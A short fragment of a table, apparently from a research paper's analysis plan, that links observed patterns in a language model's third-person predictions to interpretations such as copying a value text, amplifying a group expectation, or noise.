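| The value text has less effect only with the mismatched label. | Some influence of the group expectation, but not necessarily amplification |
| Answers are too extreme when the label and text match, and the other conditions are missing. | Undecided between copying and amplification |
| The model's third-person predictions equal the stated position whenever there is a value text. | Undecided between copying the text and acting on a mistaken belief about such people |
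| All effects grow by the same factor, including those on unrelated questions. | Greater confidence in general, with copying and amplification undecided |
| Conditions differ no more than wordings do, or than one condition differs from its own repeat. | Undecided, because the measurements are too noisy |
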